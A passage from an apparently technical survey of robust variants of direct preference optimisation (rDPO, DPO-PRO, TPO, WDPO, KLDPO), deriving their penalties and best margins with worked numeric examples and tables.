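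The main experiment of Chowdhury and colleagues suits rDPO well. A GPT-2 model continued the first 20 tokens of film reviews, and a sentiment classifier labelled the more positive continuation as preferred. The researchers then flipped 40% of the training labels. After 1,000 steps, rDPO had a mean reward of 0.99, the same as DPO trained on clean labels. On the flipped labels, plain DPO reached 0.88 and label smoothing only 0.83. Since the true preference was the same at training and at test, large margins were correct, and a method that shrinks them could only do worse. The researchers also knew the flip rate because they had chosen it, whereas in practice they recommend tuning it by cross-validation. Label smoothing did help when they applied it to a separate reward model and then ran reinforcement learning. It raised the reward from 0.78 to 0.87, while their correction reached 0.94.

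Jian and Yang compared rDPO with their own method, TPO, on poisoned labels. rDPO was the best method when the attacker flipped labels at random. When the attacker flipped the pairs with the largest reward gaps, TPO did better at the higher poisoning rates. This fits the formulas, because a correction for random flips assumes that every pair is equally likely to be flipped.

### An absolute value for soft labels

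In Kim and colleagues' DPO-PRO, the adversary may replace a pair's soft label $q$ with any probability $p$ that satisfies

$$\frac{(p-q)^2}{q(1-q)} \le \rho.$$

The left side is the $\chi^2$ divergence between two yes-or-no distributions. Solving for $p$ gives the limit already mentioned, a move of at most $c = \sqrt{\rho\,q(1-q)}$ in either direction, as long as the result stays between 0 and 1. The expected loss under $p$ is $p\,\varphi(m) + (1-p)\,\varphi(-m)$. Its slope in $p$ is $\varphi(m) - \varphi(-m) = -m$, so for a positive margin the adversary lowers $p$ to $q - c$, and for a negative margin it raises $p$ to $q + c$. Either way the loss increases by $c$ times the size of the margin:

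$$\underbrace{q\,\varphi(m) + (1-q)\,\varphi(-m)}_{\text{expected DPO loss}} \;+\; c\,|m|.$$

If $q+c$ exceeds 1 or $q-c$ falls below 0, the adversary stops at the boundary and the coefficient is smaller. For radii up to 1, the smaller coefficient affects only pairs that the policy ranks against a nearly unanimous label, so it does not change the best margin.

Kim and colleagues describe the penalty as the product of two factors. The coefficient $c$ is largest when opinion is evenly split, and $|m|$ measures the policy's confidence. They do not calculate the best margin, but it follows from their formula. Take $q$ above one half. For positive $m$ the slope of the loss is $\sigma(m) - q + c$, which is zero when

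$$\sigma(m) = q - c.$$

This has a positive solution only if $q - c$ exceeds one half. Otherwise, the loss rises as $m$ moves above zero. It also rises as $m$ moves below zero, because the label term and the penalty both increase. The kink in the penalty therefore keeps the best margin at exactly zero. The case of $q$ below one half is symmetric.

So a pair stays at the reference policy's odds whenever $|q - \tfrac12| \le c$. To see which pairs these are, square both sides and write $q(1-q)$ as $\tfrac14 - (q-\tfrac12)^2$:

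$$(q-\tfrac12)^2 \le \rho\left[\tfrac14 - (q-\tfrac12)^2\right] \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad \left|q-\tfrac12\right| \le \tfrac12\sqrt{\frac{\rho}{1+\rho}}.$$

At $\rho = 0.008$, the smallest radius in Kim and colleagues' experiments, this covers soft labels from about 0.46 to 0.54. The range is 0.41 to 0.59 at $\rho = 0.03$ and 0.35 to 0.65 at $\rho = 0.1$.

For $q = 0.6$ and $\rho = 0.03$, the coefficient is $\sqrt{0.03 \times 0.24} \approx 0.085$. The policy should then fit a probability of $0.6 - 0.085 = 0.515$, which gives a margin of 0.06 instead of 0.41. At $\rho = 0.1$ the coefficient is 0.155, and $0.6 - 0.155$ is below one half, so the margin is zero. The same calculation gives the other entries in this table.

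| Soft label $q$ | Best margin, no penalty | $\rho = 0.03$ | $\rho = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.41 | 0.06 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 1.39 | 1.00 | 0.72 |
| 0.9 | 2.20 | 1.72 | 1.42 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 3.58 | 3.14 |
| 1 | no finite minimum | no finite minimum | no finite minimum |

Kim and colleagues say that the penalty fades when the label is strong. Its coefficient does, but its effect on the margin does not fade in the same way. At $q = 0.99$ and $\rho = 0.1$ the coefficient is only 0.03, but that is three times the label's uncertainty, $1 - q = 0.01$, and it lowers the best margin by 1.46. At $q = 0.8$ the coefficient is four times as large but lowers the best margin by only 0.66. The protection then disappears abruptly at $q = 1$, so the margin has no upper limit for a pair with 100 votes out of 100, while the target is 3.14 for a pair with 99.

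The homework helper illustrates the trade-off. Its pooled label was 0.76 in training and fell to 0.34 when parents became the main users. The unpenalised margin is 1.15, and a radius of 0.1 reduces it to 0.51. This raises the expected loss on the pair from 0.55 to 0.59 if the users do not change, but lowers it from 1.04 to 0.81 if parents become the main users. A margin of zero would give a loss of 0.69 in both cases. The penalty cannot reduce the loss for parents below 0.69, because it only shrinks the margin learned from the pupils towards zero. The policy would need labels from parents to learn that they prefer the worked explanation.

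### Where soft labels come from

With a yes-or-no label, $q(1-q)$ is zero, so DPO-PRO is identical to DPO. The $\chi^2$ divergence is then undefined, because its denominator is zero. Kim and colleagues avoid this by multiplying the constraint by $q(1-q)$, which leaves $p = q$ as the only option. They say this treats yes-or-no labels as ground truth, which is a strong assumption when a pair has only one vote.

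Their remedy of replacing the label 1 with $1-\epsilon$ turns out to reproduce Jian and Yang's hinge. For a positive margin, the adversary lowers the label further, to $1-\epsilon-c$. For a negative margin, it raises the label back to 1 if the radius allows, which it does when $\epsilon \le \rho/(1+\rho)$. The loss is then

$$\varphi(m) + (\epsilon + c)\,\max(m,0), \qquad c = \sqrt{\rho\,\epsilon(1-\epsilon)}.$$

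With $\epsilon = 0.05$ and $\rho = 0.1$, this is a hinge with a radius of about 0.12 and a best margin of 2.00. A team with only yes-or-no labels may as well use the hinge directly and tune one parameter instead of two.

The most direct way to get a real soft label is to average several annotators' votes, but a few votes give a very coarse label. With three annotators and $\rho = 0.1$, a two-to-one vote gives a best margin of 0.07, and a unanimous vote gives no finite best margin. In effect, the method ignores the split pairs and runs plain DPO on the rest. Three annotators agree about half the time on a pair with 80% support, so the method protects such a pair only about half the time. A common statistical fix is to add one imaginary vote to each side, which changes the label for a unanimous vote to 0.8 and gives a best margin of 0.72.

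Developers increasingly use a language model as the judge. Kim and colleagues list three ways to get a soft label from one: ask the same question several times and average the answers, ask for a numerical score, or read off the probabilities it assigns to the two possible answers. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) uses the last approach. The researchers gave the judge, Google's PaLM 2-L, a prompt with two numbered responses and an unfinished sentence announcing the better one, then computed the soft label from the probabilities of "(1)" and "(2)" as the next token. Judges tend to favour a response because of its position, so the researchers repeated the question with the order reversed and averaged the results.

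On the popular preference datasets, most of these labels fell between 0.95 and 1. This may be because the responses differed clearly in quality or because the judge was overconfident. The distinction matters for a penalty because a judge's confidence in its answer does not estimate how many people would agree with it.

A reward model can also supply soft labels. The Bradley–Terry model converts a reward gap of 1 into $q = 0.73$ and a gap of 2 into $q = 0.88$, so the labels depend on the scale of the rewards. With $\rho = 0.1$, the best margins for these labels are 0.37 and 1.26. A reward model that doubles every gap therefore more than triples the margin on this pair, and the penalty does not correct the error. Calibrating the reward model against held-out votes is worthwhile before choosing a radius.

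### Whether close calls should count for less

DPO-PRO assumes that a pair with evenly split preferences should leave the policy unchanged. Two published objections to this kind of treatment lead to different conclusions.

*Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* criticises the ordinary soft-label loss, which is DPO-PRO without the penalty. That loss has gradient weight $q - \sigma(m)$, so when $q = 0.5$ it pulls the margin back to zero if training on other pairs has moved it. The paper regards such updates as unnecessary, since both responses are equally good. (The updates restore the reference policy's odds, which may be far from even, although the paper describes them as forcing the two likelihoods into balance.) Its alternative multiplies the margin by $2q-1$ inside the DPO loss, giving $\varphi\big((2q-1)m\big)$, so an evenly split pair has no effect. At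 a margin of zero, the gradient weight is the same as for ordinary soft labels, but it stays positive at every margin for any $q$ above one half, so a pair with 60% support again has no finite best margin.

In the paper's experiments, the stronger push produced better text. The researchers trained a small PaLM 2 model to write plans for everyday tasks, using data with many soft labels between 0.7 and 0.9, and had a judge compare its plans with GPT-4's. The model won 66% of comparisons after DPO with yes-or-no labels, 36% with ordinary soft labels and 72% with the new loss. The researchers explain that the ordinary soft-label loss reproduces the distribution of preferences accurately, but a deployed model that always picks its most probable next word needs the best response to be clearly more probable than the others.

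However, the model that judged the plans also supplied the training labels, so these win rates measure performance without any preference shift. A separate test, which did involve a shift in responses, measured how well each trained policy could predict the judge's choice between two plans. DPO was right 94% of the time when the plans came from the same sources as the training pairs, but only 62% when they involved GPT-4 and 66% when they involved GPT-3.5. The ordinary soft-label loss had the best average accuracy. Smaller margins therefore made the policy better at judging unfamiliar responses but worse at writing plans. DPO-PRO shrinks margins further than soft labels alone, so it should also write worse responses when preferences don't change. In Kim and colleagues' health experiment, plain DPO also did best when the labels had no added noise.

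Rho gives closely matched pairs more influence than ordinary DPO does. His method trains a reward model, then reweights each pair so that the target margin is the reward gap times a coefficient, which is above 1 for small gaps and below 1 for large ones. With a coefficient of 2, a pair with 60% support gets a target of 0.81, whereas DPO-PRO at $\rho = 0.1$ gives it zero. Rho argues that the model has little left to learn from easy pairs, which mainly cause overfitting, and that the useful information is in subtle preferences. On a summarisation task, his method beat DPO and two of its variants. He warns that a large coefficient can make the policy overfit to noise in the difficult pairs.

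Either treatment can be right, depending on why annotators disagree. The vote between two summaries may be close because 40% of annotators missed a small factual error in one of them. The accurate summary would still serve the next group of users better, and amplifying the majority's choice helps the policy learn it. But if 60% of annotators simply like a casual greeting, a slightly different population could reverse the majority, and doubling the margin doubles the extra loss when that happens. The soft label is 0.6 in both cases, but developers can tell them apart by having experts check a sample of close pairs, or by comparing agreement within and across groups as described earlier.

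## Penalising sensitivity to the wording of prompts and responses

The penalties on large margins treat every prompt and response as fixed, but users phrase the same request in many ways. A policy that ranks two answers correctly after "summarise this letter" may reverse the ranking after "give me the gist of this letter". Two methods guard against this by penalising how fast the loss changes when the text changes slightly: WDPO (Wasserstein DPO), from Xu and colleagues, and the prompt term in Jian and Yang's TPO. Both start from an uncertainty set based on the Wasserstein distance.

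### From moving data to a search around each example

The Wasserstein distance is the cost of the cheapest way to turn one distribution into another by moving probability between examples. If $d(z,z')$ is the distance between two examples, the version of order $p$ is

$$W_p(P,Q) = \Big(\min_{\text{plans}}\ \text{average of } d(z,z')^p\Big)^{1/p},$$

where a plan pairs each bit of probability in $P$ with its destination in $Q$. A higher order makes long moves more expensive. Moving every example by 0.1 gives a distance of 0.1 at any order. Moving 10% of the examples by 1 also gives 0.1 at order 1, but it gives $\sqrt{0.1} \approx 0.32$ at order 2.

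Finding the worst distribution within a radius $\rho$ looks hopeless, because the set contains infinitely many distributions. A duality result reduces it to a separate search around each training example. In the form stated by Gao, Chen and Kleywegt (2017), in *Distributional Robustness and Regularization in Statistical Learning*, it reads

$$\max_{W_p(P,P_0)\le\rho} \mathbb{E}_P[\ell(z)] \;=\; \min_{\lambda\ge 0}\Big\{\lambda\rho^p + \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \max_{z}\big[\ell(z) - \lambda\, d(z,z_i)^p\big]\Big\}.$$

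One can read $\lambda$ as the strength of the penalty for altering a training example. For a given $\lambda$, the adversary looks for the altered version of each example $z_i$ that has the highest loss after subtracting this penalty.

Any distribution within the radius has an average movement cost of at most $\rho^p$, so subtracting $\lambda$ times that cost from the expected loss and adding $\lambda\rho^p$ never lowers it. The right-hand side is therefore at least as large as the left for every $\lambda \ge 0$. It is harder to show that the two sides are equal at the minimising $\lambda$. This requires a loss that grows no faster than the movement cost, since otherwise the worst case can be infinite.

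### The gradient penalty in WDPO

WDPO uses order 2 and assumes that the moves are small. Write $g_i$ for the gradient of the loss with respect to example $i$. A small move $\delta$ then changes the loss by about $g_i \cdot \delta$, and the search around that example has a simple answer:

$$\max_\delta\big[g_i\cdot\delta - \lambda\|\delta\|^2\big] = \frac{\|g_i\|^2}{4\lambda}, \qquad \text{reached at } \delta = \frac{g_i}{2\lambda}.$$

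Let $G$ be the root mean square of the gradient norms, $G = \sqrt{\tfrac1n\sum_i\|g_i\|^2}$. What remains is to minimise $\lambda\rho^2 + G^2/(4\lambda)$ over the price. The best price is $\lambda = G/(2\rho)$, at which both terms equal $\rho G/2$. The worst case is therefore approximately

$$\underbrace{\frac1n\sum_i \ell(z_i)}_{\text{DPO loss}} + \underbrace{\rho\,\sqrt{\frac1n\sum_i\|\nabla_z \ell(z_i)\|^2}}_{\text{penalty}}.$$

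Substituting the optimal multiplier into the formula for $\delta$ shows that the adversary moves example $i$ by $\rho\, g_i/G$, so it moves more sensitive examples further. For two examples with gradient norms 3 and 1, and $\rho = 0.1$, the penalty is 0.22 and the adversary moves the examples by distances of 0.13 and 0.04.

This derivation ignores curvature, so Xu and colleagues bound the error using a theorem from the published version of Gao and colleagues' paper. As they state it, the theorem assumes that the order is 2 and that the radius shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$ as the number of pairs $n$ grows. The error is then of order $1/n$ with high probability. With 10,000 pairs, $1/\sqrt n$ is 0.01 and $1/n$ is 0.0001, so the penalty should be much larger than the error.

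A shrinking radius suits sampling error, which also falls as $1/\sqrt n$, but not a shift between training and deployment. A developer worried about such a shift would keep the radius fixed, and the theorem would then no longer imply that the approximation improves with more data.

The training code uses a different penalty again. When training is split across many processors, each handles only a few pairs at a time, so its root mean square is noisy. Xu and colleagues therefore add $\rho\|\nabla_z\ell(z_i)\|^2$ to the loss of each pair. They justify this as an upper bound because $\sqrt x < x$ when $x > 1$, but the inequality reverses when $0 < x < 1$. If $G = 0.1$, for example, the derived penalty is $0.1\rho$ and the one in the code is $0.01\rho$.

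The squared penalty equals the gain $\|g_i\|^2/(4\lambda)$ from the search above with $\lambda$ fixed at $1/(4\rho)$, so the developer sets how heavily movement is penalised and lets the total amount of movement vary. The derived penalty, a root mean square, has a kink where all the gradients are zero, so it could hold sensitivity at exactly zero. The squared penalty used in the code is smooth there and can only shrink sensitivity.

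### What the gradient measures in text

A language model receives text as tokens, which are whole numbers standing for words or parts of words. The model's first layer, the embedding layer, replaces each token with a vector. Xu and colleagues take the gradient with respect to these vectors, because it can't be taken with respect to whole numbers. A small move in WDPO is therefore a slight change to the vectors, and the changed vectors usually don't correspond to actual words.

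The model reads each response after its prompt, so the vectors cover both. Each response token enters the loss both as context for the tokens that follow it and as a target to which the policy assigns a probability. Opening a response with "Hi" instead of "Dear Sir" would change both the context and the target, but moving a token's vector changes only the context. WDPO's gradient therefore captures sensitivity to the wording of prompts more fully than sensitivity to the wording of responses.

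The label has no gradient either. Xu and colleagues include it in their uncertainty set, but a yes-or-no label cannot change by a small amount, so the gradient penalty leaves every label unchanged. This is awkward for a method motivated mainly by preference shift. Xu and colleagues report that WDPO was more robust than DPO when simulated preferences changed, but the penalty gives no direct reason to expect this.

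### Why the penalty fades on well-fitted pairs

The DPO loss depends on the text only through the margin, so the chain rule splits the gradient norm of a pair into two factors:

$$\|\nabla_z\,\varphi(m)\| = \sigma(-m)\,\|\nabla_z m\|.$$

The first factor is the ordinary gradient weight of DPO, and the second is the sensitivity $S$ of the margin to the wording.

Training can lower the penalty by reducing $S$, which is the intended effect. Suppose the policy could reach a margin of 2 by putting either a weight of 20 on a minor stylistic cue that differs by 0.1 between the responses, or a weight of 1 on a feature that differs by 2. With $\rho = 0.1$, the penalty on this pair alone is 0.24 for the stylistic cue and 0.012 for the other feature. The DPO loss without the penalty is the same in both cases.

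Training can also lower the penalty by raising the margin, since $\sigma(-m)$ then shrinks. For a single pair with fixed $S$, the loss $\varphi(m) + \rho\,\sigma(-m)\,S$ has gradient weight

$$\sigma(-m)\,\big[1 + \rho\, S\,\sigma(m)\big].$$

At $m = 2$, $S = 5$ and $\rho = 0.1$, this weight is 1.44 times the weight under plain DPO. This penalty can increase large margins, whereas the hinge and the absolute value from the previous section reduce them.

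A well-fitted pair can therefore stay very sensitive and incur only a small penalty. At a margin of 4, a pair with $S = 10$ has a gradient norm of 0.18, the same as a pair with $S = 0.36$ at a margin of zero. Yet if the first pair's margin keeps falling at a rate of 10, a move of length 0.5 lowers it from 4 to −1 and raises the loss from 0.02 to 1.31. The gradient at the original wording barely reflects this, because the logistic loss is nearly flat there.

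### Order 1 penalises the weights instead

With order 1, the penalty does not fade. Shafieezadeh-Abadeh, Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn (2015), in *Distributionally Robust Logistic Regression*, studied a model that predicts a yes-or-no label from a list of features $x$ with weights $w$. According to the review *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2019), they were the first to connect DRO with regularisation in statistical learning. If the adversary can move the features but not the labels, the worst case over an order-1 set is exactly

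$$\text{average logistic loss} + \rho\,\|w\|_*.$$

The norm $\|\cdot\|_*$ is the dual of the norm that measures distance between features, so $\|w\|_*$ is the largest change in the score $w\cdot x$ that moving $x$ a distance of 1 can cause. If distance is the largest change in any one feature, the dual norm is the sum of the absolute weights. This penalty has a kink wherever a weight is zero, so it can remove features from the model. If distance is Euclidean, the dual norm is the Euclidean length of $w$, which has a kink only where all the weights are zero.

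A one-dimensional example shows how much the order matters. Suppose a single number $x$ describes the wording of a pair, the margin is $m = wx$, and all the training data are at $x = 1$. With $\rho = 0.1$, the order-2 penalty from the gradient formula is $0.1\,|w|\,\sigma(-w)$ and the order-1 penalty is $0.1\,|w|$.

| Weight $w$ | DPO loss | Order-2 penalty | Order-1 penalty | Total, order 2 | Total, order 1 |
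|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.313 | 0.027 | 0.10 | 0.340 | 0.413 |
| 2 | 0.127 | 0.024 | 0.20 | 0.151 | 0.327 |
| 4 | 0.018 | 0.007 | 0.40 | 0.025 | 0.418 |
| 8 | 0.0003 | 0.0003 | 0.80 | 0.0006 | 0.800 |

The order-2 total keeps falling as $w$ grows, so the best weight is infinite, as in plain DPO. The order-1 total is lowest at $w = 2.20$. This matches the best margin under the hinge with radius 0.1, because both add $0.1m$ to the loss for positive margins.

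Order 1 is stricter because it lets the adversary move a little of the data very far. At $w = 4$, it can move 1% of the data by 10 units, to $x = -9$, where the loss is 36, which raises the average loss by 0.36. Moving 0.1% by 100 units raises it by 0.396, and the increase approaches the 0.40 in the table as the distance grows. Gao and colleagues prove the same formula for other losses whose slope is bounded and approaches its maximum far from the data.

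At order 2, such long moves add too much to the transport distance, but shorter ones still matter. The exact order-2 worst case at $w = 4$ raises the loss by about 0.0115, compared with 0.0072 from the gradient formula. In that worst case, the adversary moves about 0.2% of the data by almost two units, to a place where the model is badly wrong. The gradient formula misses this effect because it uses only the gradient at $x = 1$.

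Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues also allow labels to change, at a cost of $\kappa$ per flip, and the worst case then becomes

$$\lambda\rho + \text{average of }\varphi(m_i) + \text{average of }\max(0,\; m_i - \lambda\kappa),$$

where $\lambda$ is the best price that is at least $\|w\|_*$. The last term is a hinge on the margin. It follows from the identity $\varphi(-m)-\varphi(m) = m$: flipping a label gains the adversary $m$ and costs it $\lambda\kappa$, so only pairs with margins above $\lambda\kappa$ are worth flipping. A Wasserstein set that includes labels thus does penalise large margins, and WDPO loses this part when it replaces the worst case with a gradient.

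The order-1 result also applies to preference training if the policy is log-linear, a simplified class used in the theory of both Xu and colleagues and Jian and Yang. The margin is then $\beta$ times the inner product of the difference between the responses' features and the difference $\theta - \theta_{\text{ref}}$ between the policy's parameters and the reference's. If the adversary can change the feature difference, the penalty is $\rho\beta\|\theta - \theta_{\text{ref}}\|_*$, so protection against rewording also keeps the policy near the reference. For a deep network, the margin's sensitivity varies from one text to another, and no simple norm of the parameters can replace this formula.

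### Searching for a damaging prompt

Jian and Yang carry out the search around each example instead of replacing it with a formula. In TPO's prompt term, the adversary may change the prompt's embedding $h$, which consists of the vectors of all its tokens. The cost of a change $\delta$ is $\tfrac12\|\delta\|^2$, and changing a response costs infinitely much. By duality, the search for one pair is

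$$\max_\delta\Big[L(h+\delta) - \frac{\gamma}{2}\|\delta\|^2\Big],$$

where $L$ is the pair's loss, including the hinge on its margin, and $\gamma$ is the price of movement. Finding the best price at every training step would take too long, so the developer fixes $\gamma$ in advance. Each training step then has four parts:

1. Start each pair in the batch at $\delta = 0$.
2. Move $\delta$ a short way in the direction that increases the bracket fastest. If $\|\delta\|^2$ now exceeds $2\rho$, scale $\delta$ back to that limit. Repeat a set number of times. (This procedure is projected gradient ascent.)
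3. Update the weights of the groups into which the training pairs are divided, using the losses on the altered prompts.
4. Hold every $\delta$ fixed and update the policy to lower those losses.

The same $\delta$ applies to the preferred response, the rejected response and the reference policy. Because $\delta$ also applies to the reference policy, the margin is zero for every possible prompt at the start of training, when the policy equals the reference. The search therefore has zero gradient and leaves $\delta$ at zero. Later, it responds only to sensitivity that preference training has added. If the reference policy already favours a formal greeting in one context and a casual one in another, TPO does not penalise the policy for keeping that distinction.

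The hinge also affects the search. With a label radius of 0.1, the slope of $L$ is zero at a margin of 2.20, so the search has no direction to follow for a pair at its best margin either.

In their main experiments, Jian and Yang take one ascent step of size 0.001 per pair. The quadratic cost has zero slope at $\delta = 0$, so $\gamma$ has no effect on this single step, and the result is $\delta = 0.001\,g$, where $g$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the prompt embedding. To first order, updating the policy with this $\delta$ held fixed is the same as adding $0.0005\,\|g\|^2$ to the loss. In practice, TPO's prompt term and WDPO's code therefore both penalise the squared gradient norm, although TPO covers only the prompt. Xu and colleagues report larger coefficients, 0.005 and 0.01, but they trained on different data and penalised sensitivity to the responses too.

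The radius matters only if the single step goes past the limit. The radii that Jian and Yang tried, from 0.0001 to 0.01, allow moves of length 0.014 to 0.14. With a step size of 0.001, the update exceeds these lengths only if the gradient norm is above 14 at the smallest radius, or above 141 at the largest. When the limit applies, the update matches a penalty of $\sqrt{2\rho}\,\|g\|$, with the norm unsquared. In Jian and Yang's sensitivity test, accuracy rose as the radius grew from very small values and then quickly levelled off, as one would expect if larger radii no longer restrict the step.

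### Whether embedding moves resemble real rewording

Jian and Yang justify using embeddings mainly on practical grounds. Gradient ascent needs a continuous space, and earlier work on fine-tuning language models had already altered embeddings in this way. They add that the approach worked in their controlled experiments, and suggest word substitutions and paraphrases as future work.

Those experiments reworded the prompts only mildly. Each prompt was the first four tokens of a social-media post, and the test replaced at most one word, which had to be "feel", "happy", "sad", "angry", "afraid" or "love". Prompts without any of these words stayed the same. Near-synonyms often have similar vectors, so this test is close to the best case for an embedding penalty.

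Most rewording is more complicated, because a paraphrase can change the number of tokens and their order, so there may be no single $\delta$ that turns one prompt into the other. Even if there is, it may not point in the direction that the penalty controls. A prompt of 20 tokens with 1,000 numbers each has 20,000 dimensions, and a random move typically changes the loss by less than 1% as much as the worst move of the same length. Paraphrases are not random moves, but there is little reason to think that they follow the gradient. The penalty may therefore reduce sensitivity to changes that no user will make.

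Penalising sensitivity to wording may also suppress sensitivity that the policy needs. "Explain this eviction notice to the tenant" and "explain this eviction notice to the landlord" differ by one word, but the better of two responses to one prompt may be the worse response to the other. WDPO and TPO both assume that the label stays correct after a small change, which is less safe to assume when the radius is large.

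A developer can check for the problem before adding either penalty, for example by having a model paraphrase a few hundred training prompts, asking annotators whether the original labels still hold, and computing the policy's margin under each version. Suppose the margins for three phrasings of one request are 2.1, 1.8 and −0.4. The losses are 0.12, 0.15 and 0.91, so the average is 0.39 and the worst is 0.91. Training on the worst loss puts all the weight on the phrasing that fails. This is also a robust objective, with a kink where two phrasings tie for the largest loss. It requires several extra passes through the model for each pair, but its uncertainty set contains only prompts that somebody might write.

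## Reweighting pairs and groups by their loss

Worst-case training can cover a whole dataset as well as several phrasings of one prompt. Future users may bring more of the prompts and preferences that the policy handles badly, so some methods give more weight to preference pairs with high losses. But mislabelled pairs also have high losses, so other methods give high-loss pairs less weight.

The following batch of five pairs, with an average loss of 1.08, shows what each method does.

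| Pair | Loss | Margin | Gradient weight under DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 1.51 | 0.18 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.43 | 0.39 |
| C | 0.7 | −0.01 | 0.50 |
| D | 1.0 | −0.54 | 0.63 |
| E | 3.0 | −2.95 | 0.95 |

Pair E already supplies 36% of the batch's gradient weight under ordinary DPO. Reweighting multiplies each gradient weight by a second factor that depends on the loss.

### Worst cases within a batch

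Mandal and colleagues compute a new worst case for every batch. The pairs start with equal weights, and the adversary may choose any other weights within the radius. Under total variation with $\rho = 0.2$, it can move 0.2 of the weight. It takes this from pair A, which has the lowest loss, and gives it to pair E, so the weights become 0, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.4. The worst case is $1.08 + 0.2 \times (3.0 - 0.2) = 1.64$. For a batch of any size,

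$$\text{worst case} = \text{mean loss} + \rho\,\big(\text{highest loss} - \text{mean of the lowest-loss share } \rho\big),$$

which is a penalty on the gap between the worst-fitted pair and the best-fitted ones. It has a kink wherever two pairs tie for the highest loss.

In a large batch of 128 pairs with the same radius, the adversary removes the 25 best-fitted pairs and part of another, then moves all their weight to the single worst-fitted pair. That pair then has about 27 times its usual weight. If it is mislabelled, a fifth of the weight in this update goes to an error.

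The $\chi^2$ distance spreads the extra weight more evenly, because it charges for the square of each change. The best move for the adversary is to change each weight in proportion to how far the pair's loss lies from the mean, which under Mandal and colleagues' definition gives

$$\text{worst case} = \text{mean loss} + \sqrt{2\rho}\;\times\;\text{standard deviation of the losses}.$$

The standard deviation here is 0.995, so $\rho = 0.2$ gives a worst case of 1.71, with weights of 0.09, 0.13, 0.15, 0.19 and 0.44. (Without the factor of one half in that definition, as in Kim and colleagues' label penalty, the same radius gives 1.52.) This penalty has a kink only where all the losses are equal.

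The formula holds only while every weight stays positive. Above a radius of about 0.64, it would give pair A a negative weight, and training would lower the objective by fitting pair A worse. In the true worst case, no weight falls below zero, so an implementation should solve for the weights instead of adding the standard deviation to the loss.

In the reinforcement-learning version of their method, Mandal and colleagues weight prompts by a different quantity, the reward minus $\beta$ times the log-ratio to the reference policy. The prompts with the lowest values get the most weight. A prompt can therefore gain weight because its reward is low or because the policy has moved far from the reference on that prompt.

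### Exponential weights in KLDPO

KLDPO, the second method of Xu and colleagues, uses a KL set. Instead of imposing a radius, one can charge the adversary $\tau$ for each unit of KL divergence between its weights $q_i$ and equal weights. It then maximises $\sum_i q_i \ell_i - \tau \sum_i q_i \log(n q_i)$. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$q_i \propto \exp(\ell_i/\tau), \qquad \text{with maximum } \tau \log\Big(\frac1n \sum_i e^{\ell_i/\tau}\Big).$$

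The maximum is smooth everywhere. For large $\tau$ it is close to the mean loss plus the variance of the losses divided by $2\tau$, so it too penalises their spread.

At $\tau = 1$, the weights are 0.04, 0.06, 0.07, 0.10 and 0.73. The expected loss under these weights is 2.36, and their KL divergence from equal weights is 0.65. The radius changes during training even if the temperature is fixed. At the start, all the losses are equal, so the weights are equal at any temperature. As the losses spread out, the same temperature allows a larger shift.

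At $\tau = 1$, the factor $e^{\ell}$ equals $1 + e^{-m}$. Multiplying it by the DPO gradient weight $\sigma(-m)$ gives $e^{-m}$, the gradient weight of the exponential loss, which the classification algorithm AdaBoost uses. At a margin of −5, this weight is 148 before the normalisation that all pairs share, compared with 0.99 for DPO, so one flipped label on an easy pair can dominate a batch.

The same calculation shows how KLDPO changes the best margin. Suppose that the dataset contains many votes on a pair as separate examples, and that a share $q$ of them favours the first response. At the best margin, the two kinds of vote pull equally hard:

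$$q\,\sigma(m)^{-1/\tau}\,\sigma(-m) = (1-q)\,\sigma(-m)^{-1/\tau}\,\sigma(m).$$

Since $\sigma(m)/\sigma(-m) = e^{m}$, the solution is

$$m = \frac{\tau}{1+\tau}\,\log\frac{q}{1-q}.$$

At $\tau = 1$, KLDPO halves every margin that ordinary DPO would learn from such votes, so a pair with 80% support gets a margin of 0.69 instead of 1.39. KLDPO sets a margin to exactly zero only when the votes are evenly split, whereas DPO-PRO's absolute-value penalty can also do so when they are uneven. Neither method has a finite best margin for a unanimous pair.

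Xu and colleagues report temperatures of 0.05 and 0.1 for a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, and 0.005 to 0.01 for models with 3 and 8 billion. On the batch above, even $\tau = 0.1$ gives pair E about 500 million times the weight of pair D, so the update would use only one of the five pairs. They mention no rescaling of the losses before applying the temperature.

However, their Llama runs used $\beta = 0.01$, which keeps the losses close to their starting value of 0.69. Suppose that the policy's log-ratio is 5 higher for the preferred response than for the rejected one in one pair, and 5 lower in another. The margins are then 0.05 and −0.05, and the losses differ by exactly 0.05. The weight of the second pair relative to the first depends on the temperature:

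| Temperature $\tau$ | Relative weight of the worse-fitted pair |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.6 |
| 0.05 | 2.7 |
| 0.01 | 148 |
| 0.005 | about 22,000 |

A log-ratio difference of 5 is 0.025 per token in a response of 200 tokens, so the higher temperatures have a mild effect in these runs. At a temperature of 0.005, a few pairs in each batch get most of the weight unless training has barely moved the policy. The formula for the best margin implies that this temperature also shrinks margins learned from divided votes to about 0.5% of their usual size. Its main effect is to pull the policy strongly towards the reference policy, which partly offsets the weak pull of such a small $\beta$.

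The published algorithm subtracts the batch's mean loss inside the exponent, and Xu and colleagues gather losses from all processors to compute that mean accurately. The subtraction has no effect if the weights are then scaled to sum to one. Without this scaling, pair E at $\tau = 0.1$ gets a weight of $e^{19.2}$, or about 200 million, and the update is useless without clipping.

The code also has to hold the weights fixed when computing the gradient. Differentiating through them multiplies the weight of pair $i$ by $1 + (\ell_i - L)/\tau$, where $L$ is the weighted loss. At $\tau = 1$ this gives pair A a coefficient of −0.05, so training would raise its loss.

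Concentrating on a few pairs also has a statistical drawback. For log-linear policies, Xu and colleagues prove that the error in KLDPO's parameters shrinks at least as fast as $n^{-1/4}$, compared with $n^{-1/2}$ for DPO. They leave open whether a better proof would close this gap. The number of pairs in the KL bound also grows in proportion to $e^{L_{\max}/\tau_{\min}}$, where $L_{\max}$ is the largest possible loss and $\tau_{\min}$ the lowest temperature the worst case can require. With a largest loss of 3, this factor is 20 at a temperature of 1 and about $10^{13}$ at 0.1. Nobody should take the second figure literally, but it reflects the fact that at low temperatures the result depends on the few most extreme pairs in the sample.

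### Weighting groups instead of pairs

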